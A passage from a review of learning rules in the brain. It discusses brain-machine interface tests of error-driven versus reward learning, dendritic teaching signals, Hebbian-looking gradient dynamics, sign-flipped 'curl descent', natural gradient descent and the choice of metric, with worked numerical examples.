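After the experimenter changes the weights d_i, the brain cannot immediately know the new ones. If it learns by calculating an error for each neuron, it has to use old or estimated weights m_i, and it changes neuron i's activity in proportion to m_i (T − v). If it learns from random variation and reward, as in the birdsong model, it needs no estimate, and the average change is proportional to d_i (T − v). Suppose a neuron used to push the cursor right and now pushes it up. A brain that calculates errors with the old weights will adjust this neuron after horizontal errors, while one that learns from reward will adjust it after vertical errors.

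In *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) tested whether an experimenter could detect this difference. They trained a recurrent network to move a cursor, switched to a new mapping whose alignment with the old one was 0.5, and trained identical copies of the network with each method. They estimated how each activity pattern led to the next, early and late in training, and compared the change with what each method predicted.

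The comparison identified the correct method as long as the learner's weights differed enough from the true ones, and it did not require knowledge of the synapses. Portes and colleagues could also estimate m_i from activity recorded before the switch, as an experimenter would have to.

Several conditions made the test fail. If the learner gradually improved its estimate, the two methods became indistinguishable. Strong feedback about the cursor made reward learning look supervised, because this feedback dominated the network's activity. Correlated noise also caused trouble. If C now stands for the covariance of the neurons' random variation, reward learning changes activity on average in proportion to

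Σ_j C_ij d_j (T − v)

and follows the true gradient only if the variation is independent and equally large in all neurons. This expression has the same form as the earlier estimate of the feedback weights, so a reward learner with correlated noise can resemble a supervised learner with inaccurate feedback. In the simulations, the test could not reliably identify supervised learning when the noise had very few dimensions.

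*Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain machine interfaces* (2025), a conference poster, compared several proposed learning strategies with data from monkeys. A combination that included learning with and without an internal model of the cursor fitted the data best. Some changes in activity did not fit any of the strategies.

### Teaching signals in dendrites

Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues looked more directly for the error signal itself in an experiment published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they linked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to make one group of these neurons more active and the other less active. The mice learned to do this within a week.

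The researchers recorded activity in the cell bodies and dendrites of these neurons every day. As the mice learned, the dendrites of the two groups received opposite error signals. A reward signal sent equally to every neuron cannot by itself explain this difference. When the researchers inhibited the error signals, the mice failed to learn the task. Harnett calls the result the first biological evidence in the cortex for learning from signals specific to individual neurons.

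The result doesn't establish how specific the signals are. Opposite signals in two groups show that the brain distinguished between the groups, but they don't show that it calculated ten separate errors. One signed error could produce both signals if it reached the groups through feedback connections with opposite effects, much like the low-dimensional feedback in artificial networks. This might be enough for learning, because if all the neurons have weights of equal size, adjusting each neuron requires only the cursor's error and the sign of that neuron's weight.

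Inhibiting the dendrites may also have disrupted their ordinary role in making the neurons fire, so the failure to learn does not prove that the dendritic signals changed synapses. The experiment does not show how the brain discovered which neurons belonged to which group. Evolution could not have provided the right feedback connections in advance, as it did in the electric fish, because the interface was artificial.

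*Local processors*, a review of computation in dendrites, describes one way a neuron could use such signals. Apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the cortex, receive a teaching signal from other areas. Basal dendrites, near the cell body, receive the input the neuron should learn from. Synapses then change in response to the mismatch between the two. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, a study of how mice correct their licks, notes that it is still unclear what these dendrites calculate and how this relates to particular actions.

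The two sets of dendrites also follow different plasticity rules. In 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama tracked single synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. On basal dendrites, synapses strengthened when their activity coincided with the neuron's spikes, as Hebb's proposal predicts. On apical dendrites, synapses strengthened when they were active together with nearby synapses. Preventing the neuron from spiking reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones.

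This weakens an assumption behind the rank of a Hebbian step, which is that every synapse on a neuron shares one postsynaptic factor. If the apical and basal dendrites each had a single factor, the changes across a network could have rank 2. If each stretch of apical dendrite had its own factor, the rank could be much higher, and a network of N neurons would have many more than N numbers to control its synapses. But this freedom would bring the changes closer to the gradient only if the activity of neighbouring synapses carried information about the error. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama did not use an interface with known weights, so they could not compare the changes with a gradient.

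### When gradient descent looks Hebbian

Even a direct measurement of synaptic change can mislead. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, show that gradient descent can produce Hebbian-looking changes if the weights also decay. Let a synapse change by a learning signal g_ij minus a decay γ w_ij. When learning settles, the two balance on average:

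⟨g_ij⟩ = γ w_ij

For neurons whose rates equal their total input, we can multiply this by the average Hebbian product and add up over all synapses:

Σ_ij ⟨g_ij⟩ ⟨r_i r_j⟩ = γ Σ_i ⟨r_i²⟩

The right side is positive, so the average learning signal points within 90 degrees of the average Hebbian change. The calculation does not depend on where the learning signal comes from.

For a synapse with r_j = 1, a target of 2.2 and γ = 0.1, the weight settles at 2. The neuron then fires at 2, and the remaining error of 0.2 pushes the weight up as fast as decay pulls it down. An experimenter who measured the fast learning signal but missed the slow decay would see the synapse strengthen whenever both neurons fire.

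Koplow and colleagues trained networks to imitate the output of another network, and measured the alignment between the learning signal and the Hebbian change at the end of training:

| Network | Learning signal | No decay | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feedforward network | Gradient | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Small feedforward network | Direct random feedback | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
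| Small feedforward network | Output of a random network | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | Gradient | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | Output of a random network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The random network's output contains no information about the task, yet it too can look Hebbian. A synapse can therefore look Hebbian without learning anything useful.

Noise has the opposite effect. If the weight in the example fluctuates around 2 with variance σ², the average product of the learning signal and the Hebbian change is 0.4 − σ². The signal looks anti-Hebbian once σ² exceeds 0.4, because the correction lowers the weight when noise has made it too large. In general, the decay needed to cancel this effect grows in proportion to the noise variance, and the simulations of small networks matched this prediction.

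The theory is less reliable for larger networks. In these, Koplow and colleagues sometimes found anti-Hebbian layers despite strong decay, and they could not consistently reproduce the effect of noise beyond the last few layers. The networks that performed best on new data usually had little Hebbian or anti-Hebbian alignment. The argument applies most directly when learning has nearly settled, although the alignment often appeared much earlier. Real synapses probably do not all decay at the same rate, but the theory allows for different rates in different neurons.

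Other rules can be equally hard to identify. Bredenberg and Savin give the example of plasticity that appears to balance a neuron's excitatory and inhibitory inputs. The balance could be the purpose of the rule or a by-product of the network learning to predict its sensory input. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* cites a program that could identify how an artificial network had learned by analyzing its weights and activity. But the program was trained on networks whose learning rules were already known, and no such examples exist for the brain.

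A brain–computer interface can avoid this problem by changing a neuron's error without first changing its activity. Suppose the experimenter reverses the sign of d_i for one neuron. If its inputs, its firing and the cursor's error are the same as before, a Hebbian rule predicts the same synaptic changes, while gradient descent predicts the opposite ones. The opposite dendritic signals that Francioni and colleagues found are closer to the gradient descent prediction. These signals might guide plasticity, but they are not measurements of the synapses themselves.

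## When synapses in one network learn with opposite signs

A dendritic signal to fire more helps only if the neuron's synapses then change in the direction that increases firing. All the gradient-following rules described so far depend on this. In real tissue, the same activity can strengthen one synapse and weaken another, so a synapse could receive the correct error signal and still change in the wrong direction.

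### Hebbian and anti-Hebbian synapses

Joint activity strengthens a Hebbian synapse and weakens an anti-Hebbian one. The effect on the receiving neuron also depends on whether the sending neuron is excitatory or inhibitory. With rates of 10 and 5, η = 0.002 and initial weights of 0.5 or −0.5, there are four cases:

| Sending neuron | Hebbian synapse | Anti-Hebbian synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory | 0.5 → 0.6, receiver fires more | 0.5 → 0.4, receiver fires less |
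| Inhibitory | −0.5 → −0.6, receiver fires less | −0.5 → −0.4, receiver fires more |

Ninou and colleagues cite evidence that a synapse's learning rule is unrelated to whether its sending neuron is excitatory or inhibitory, or to any other known feature of the circuit. If so, nothing obvious coordinates the signs of the learning rules across a network.

Some tasks need a reversed sign. In the electric fish, an anti-Hebbian rule cancels the fish's own pulse. Signs can also change. The reward-modulated rule becomes anti-Hebbian when the outcome is worse than usual, and Zenke Lab describes a model in which inhibitory neurons that suppress other inhibitory neurons control the sign of plasticity. The difficult case is a synapse whose learning rule has a fixed sign that is wrong for the task.

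### Reversing the sign for some neurons

To study this case, Ninou and colleagues gave every synapse its exact gradient and then reversed the changes at all the outgoing synapses of some neurons:

Δw_ij = η d_j e_i r_j

Here e_i is the error that backpropagation assigns to the receiving neuron, and d_j is 1 for an ordinary sending neuron and −1 for a flipped one. For a single example, the step still has rank 1 because d_j r_j is one number per sending neuron. Ninou and colleagues call the rule curl descent.

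If a layer receives input from both ordinary and flipped neurons, these changes are not gradient descent on the original loss or on any other. Suppose two hidden neurons both fire at 1, their output weights are v_1 and v_2, and the target is 0. The output is v_1 + v_2. If neuron 2 is flipped, the weights change at the rates

dv_1/dt = −(v_1 + v_2)

dv_2/dt = v_1 + v_2

Raising v_2 by 1 lowers the first rate by 1, but raising v_1 by 1 raises the second rate by 1. If the rates were the downhill slopes of a smooth loss, these two effects would have to be equal, because the order of differentiating by v_1 and v_2 doesn't matter. Along a square path in weight space from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), the rates add up to 2, so the loss would have to drop by 2 and yet end at its initial value.

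Plain Hebbian learning can have the same property. Ninou and colleagues show that in a recurrent network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons with weak connections, the Hebbian changes generally do not descend any loss if the inhibitory neurons receive outside input. In 2015, Cengiz Pehlevan and colleagues derived from a loss a circuit that avoids this, because only its excitatory neurons receive outside input and many possible connections are missing.

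### Two weights on a circle

The smallest example has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. Let w be the weight onto the hidden neuron, v the weight onto the output, and s the response that the network should learn. The loss is ½(s − vw)², so every pair of weights with vw = s is a solution. With the hidden neuron flipped, the weights follow

dw/dt = v (s − vw)

dv/dt = −w (s − vw)

In gradient descent the second equation has no minus sign. With the minus sign, w² + v² never changes, because the growth of one square exactly offsets the loss of the other. The weights therefore move round a circle centred on zero. The network's response changes at the rate

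d(vw)/dt = (v² − w²)(s − vw)

The weight w learns in the right direction and v learns in the wrong one. Changes in w affect the output in proportion to v, and changes in v affect it in proportion to w. The error therefore shrinks if |v| > |w| and grows if |v| < |w|, so the half of the solutions with |v| > |w| remain stable and the other half become unstable.

The circle must also be large enough to reach a solution. The solutions closest to zero have w = v = √s (or both negative), so the initial weights need w² + v² of at least 2s. (The paper puts this boundary at s, apparently a slip, because vw cannot exceed half of w² + v².) For s = 2 and very small steps, four starting points show the possible outcomes:

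| Initial w, v | Gradient descent ends at | Flipped rule ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.8 | 1.08, 1.85 | 1.19, 1.68 |
| 2, 0.9 | 2.04, 0.98 | −1.03, −1.93 |
| 2, −2 | 0, 0 (loss of 2) | −0.73, −2.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.41, 1.41 | Nowhere, it circles forever |

The solution nearest the second starting point is unstable under the flipped rule. The loss rises from 0.02 to 9.7 as the weights move around the circle to the opposite side, where they reach a solution with both signs reversed. From the third starting point, gradient descent converges to a saddle point, where both slopes are zero but the loss is not at its minimum. The flipped rule avoids the saddle point, but it fails when the initial weights are small, a case in which gradient descent works.

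### Networks with many neurons

Ninou and colleagues extended the analysis to a linear network with M input neurons, N hidden neurons and one output. Let W be the matrix of weights onto the hidden neurons, v the list of output weights, and E the list of M remaining errors, one for the network's response to each input. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable,

dE/dt = −E (|v|² D₁ + Wᵀ D₂ W)

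where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the signs d_j of the input neurons and the hidden neurons. With one input and one hidden neuron, the bracket reduces to v² − w². In general, a solution is stable if all the eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets are positive.

The first term comes from learning at the synapses onto the hidden neurons, and the second from learning at the synapses onto the output. For random weights of the size that Ninou and colleagues assume, |v|² is close to 1, while the eigenvalues of WᵀW average N/M. Learning at the output synapses therefore dominates when hidden neurons greatly outnumber inputs, and can make up for wrong signs in the layer before. Solving their equations for very large networks gives the highest ratio M/N at which solutions stay stable:

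| Share of sending neurons flipped | Flipped synapses onto the hidden layer | Flipped synapses onto the output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.31 | None |
| 100% | 0.25 | None |

Ninou and colleagues summarise the middle column as a boundary near 0.3 that depends only weakly on the share of flipped neurons. With more than four hidden neurons per input, solutions would remain stable even if every synapse onto the hidden layer learned in the wrong direction. At the output, fewer than half of the synapses can be flipped without losing stability, and this limit approaches half only when hidden neurons vastly outnumber inputs.

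To see what happens beyond these limits, Ninou and colleagues simulated networks with 220 input and hidden neurons in total, training them for 100,000 passes through 250 examples. When flipped synapses onto the hidden layer made the solutions unstable, the weights fluctuated chaotically and the network did not learn the task. Flipped synapses onto the output did much less harm, and the test error usually ended up low even where the theory predicted instability. In one such network, the researchers started the weights 10⁻¹⁵ away from a solution. The error rose sharply, then fell again as the weights settled at a different, stable solution, as in the second row of the two-weight table. The researchers suspect that this recovery depends on having only one output.

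Some nonlinear networks learned faster when the learning rule had the wrong sign at one or more weights. In a network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and an S-shaped response curve, flipping the sign at one of the 1,010 weights sped up learning. The advantage grew with the amount of training data. It shrank as more output weights were flipped, but persisted with up to half of them flipped. It was smaller in networks whose neurons output zero for negative input. When the function to be learned was too complex, networks did equally badly with and without flipped signs.

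These tests used plain gradient descent for comparison, but standard optimizers have other ways of getting through flat regions of the loss. The inputs were random, and each network had one hidden layer and one output. The flipped synapses also received errors of exactly the right size, so the experiments show how much sign-flipping a network can tolerate when credit assignment is already solved.

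### Rewriting a rule as natural gradient descent

*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) seems to contradict this work. It proves that a wide class of rules that improve performance can be written as gradient descent if one measures distance in weight space differently.

The direction of steepest descent is the one that lowers the loss most for a step of a given length, so it depends on how one measures length. The usual squared length of a step (a, b) is a² + b². A metric is a symmetric matrix G that changes the squared length of a step s to sᵀGs, which must be positive for every nonzero step. Natural gradient descent follows the direction of steepest descent under such a metric, found by multiplying the ordinary steepest-descent direction by the inverse of G.

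The two-weight network provides an example. With w = 1, v = 3 and s = 4, the remaining error is 1. Gradient descent changes the two weights in the direction y = (3, 1), and the flipped rule changes them in the direction g = (3, −1). Now take

```
G =  1.25   0.75
     0.75   1.25
```

Multiplying G by g gives (3.75 − 0.75, 2.25 − 1.25) = (3, 1), which is y, so g is the direction of steepest descent under this metric. The metric gives the step (1, 1) a squared length of 4 and the step (1, −1) a squared length of 1. Moving the weights in opposite directions therefore counts as a shorter step than moving them together by the same amounts, and the loss falls further per unit of this length along g than along y.

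Shoji and colleagues show that a suitable metric exists whenever the sum of products y_1 g_1 + y_2 g_2 + … is positive, which is the condition for a small step to lower the loss. Here the sum is 9 − 1 = 8. One metric that always works is

G = y yᵀ / (yᵀg) + Σ_k u_k u_kᵀ

where the vectors u_k span all the directions at right angles to g. The first term turns g into y, and the others contribute nothing when multiplied by g. If the weights are instead w = 3 and v = 1, the directions are y = (1, 3) and g = (1, −3), and the sum is −8. No metric can work there, because g would need a squared length of −8.

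The theorem thus covers the flipped rule wherever |v| > |w|. It doesn't conflict with the proof that the rule does not descend any loss, because that proof uses the usual distance metric everywhere, while Shoji and colleagues allow a different one at each point and moment. They also give the example of a linear system that settles to zero although its motion is not the gradient of any function.

Their result includes rules that raise the loss for a while, provided the loss is lower after some fixed interval. They replace the loss with its average over that interval, which falls steadily. The result still does not cover the network that starts at w = v = 0.5. Its weights return to the same point on every lap, so no fixed function of the weights can keep falling. Ninou and colleagues make the same point. They saw no such failure in their larger networks when only a minority of the output synapses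 were flipped, but they could not rule it out.

The theorem cannot be used to predict whether a rule will work. Its proof assumes that the loss falls, and the formula for the metric G contains the gradient, so one needs to know the gradient to write down G. For finite steps, the step size must also be small enough. Shoji and colleagues say that they do not offer a learning rule.

The metric also becomes extreme when a rule is only weakly related to the gradient. Even in the least distorted metric, the squared lengths of equally long steps in different directions can differ by a factor of

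(1 + sin ψ) / (1 − sin ψ)

where ψ is the angle between the rule's step and steepest descent. This factor is 4 in the example, where the alignment is 0.8. For an alignment of 0.1, the best that a plain Hebbian step could reach with a random gradient in a network of 100 neurons, it is about 400. For the 0.001 of weight perturbation with a million synapses, it is about 4 million. Calling all these rules natural gradient descent hides large differences in how well they learn, which the alignment shows directly.

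### Which gradient?

The ordinary gradient involves a choice of metric too. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, point out that its direction depends on which number is used to describe a synapse. Their simplest example is the loss (x − 1)² with x starting at 2. After a time of 0.25 at a learning rate of 1, x has fallen to 1.61 under gradient descent on x and to 1.07 under gradient descent on √x. Both approach 1 but at different speeds, and with several variables they also take different routes.

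The rule that Albus proposed for the cerebellum multiplies each delta-rule change by the current weight. Apart from a constant factor, this is exactly steepest descent on the square roots of the weights, but not on the weights themselves. The task doesn't determine whether to describe a synapse by its weight or by the square root of its weight. A synapse can also change its probability of releasing transmitter and the size of its response to each release. These quantities have different units, so there is no natural way to compare a change in one with a change in the other.

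Surace and colleagues conclude that a theory based on gradient descent predicts little about individual synapses unless something constrains the metric. They suggest energy use as one possible constraint, since a synapse may need more energy to raise its release probability from 0.9 to 1 than from 0.5 to 0.6. Measurements of release probability and response size fit the usual metric once suitably scaled, but they probably cannot rule out a metric based on energy.

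This also affects the alignments in the earlier examples and simulations, which all use the ordinary metric on the weights. If some weight changes use far fewer of the cell's resources than others, a rule with a low alignment could still use those resources efficiently. However, a step that raises the loss raises it under any metric.

### Must effective learning follow a gradient?

Ninou and colleagues cite *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*, a 2023 article by Blake Richards and Konrad Kording, as an example of the dominant view that effective learning must follow a gradient. If this means only that small changes improve performance when they point within 90 degrees of steepest descent, it is true by the definition of slope, and the theorem of Shoji and colleagues restates it. The claim that synapses approximate the ordinary gradient is much stronger and needs separate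 evidence.

Some support for the stronger claim comes from machine learning. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* calls the case "open-and-shut" because no alternative has displaced gradient descent in the best artificial networks. That is a good reason to look for gradients in the brain, but the brain has other constraints and might use a less efficient method. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (2025) argues that gradient learning may arise easily in nature, and reports simulations in which simple evolutionary dynamics produced it without explicitly calculating a gradient.

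Whether following a gradient helps with a task also depends on the loss. Dexheimer, Gaudlitz and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent*, relate a Hebbian timing rule to gradient descent on its own loss, and prove that the rule eventually picks out the most active presynaptic neuron. This loss contains no target, so the rule does not help with a task in which the most active input is the wrong one.

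Several replies question whether the gradient is the best direction. The flipped networks show that learning can succeed even if the loss rises for a time. In *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025) object that Shoji and colleagues take for granted that natural gradient descent is optimal. They treat learning as choosing a whole path through weight space, with penalties for high loss and for changing the weights quickly. If the weights also drift on their own, the learner controls them only partly. When this drift has a rotating component, the best path can be a spiral that no form of gradient descent produces. The best path can also end away from the minimum, because holding the weights there against the drift would incur too large a penalty. Whether synapses drift in this rotating way is an empirical question.

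Learning several tasks in succession raises another problem, because the gradient for the current task ignores the earlier ones. In *Beyond gradients*, Scott and Frank (2024) control the presynaptic and postsynaptic factors of plasticity separately, which limits the changes to chosen inputs or receiving neurons. In their tests, this reduced interference between tasks and did better than gradient descent applied to each task in turn. That comparison is not evidence against using the gradient of a loss that includes all the tasks, but an animal that meets the tasks one at a time cannot calculate that gradient.

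Experiments can support gradient descent as a description without showing that synapses carry it out. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* used networks trained by gradient descent to model how a visual area changed after monkeys learned to recognise objects. The model captured the changes, but the researchers used gradient descent to find out how the area should change to serve the task. They accept that the brain may produce those changes by another mechanism.
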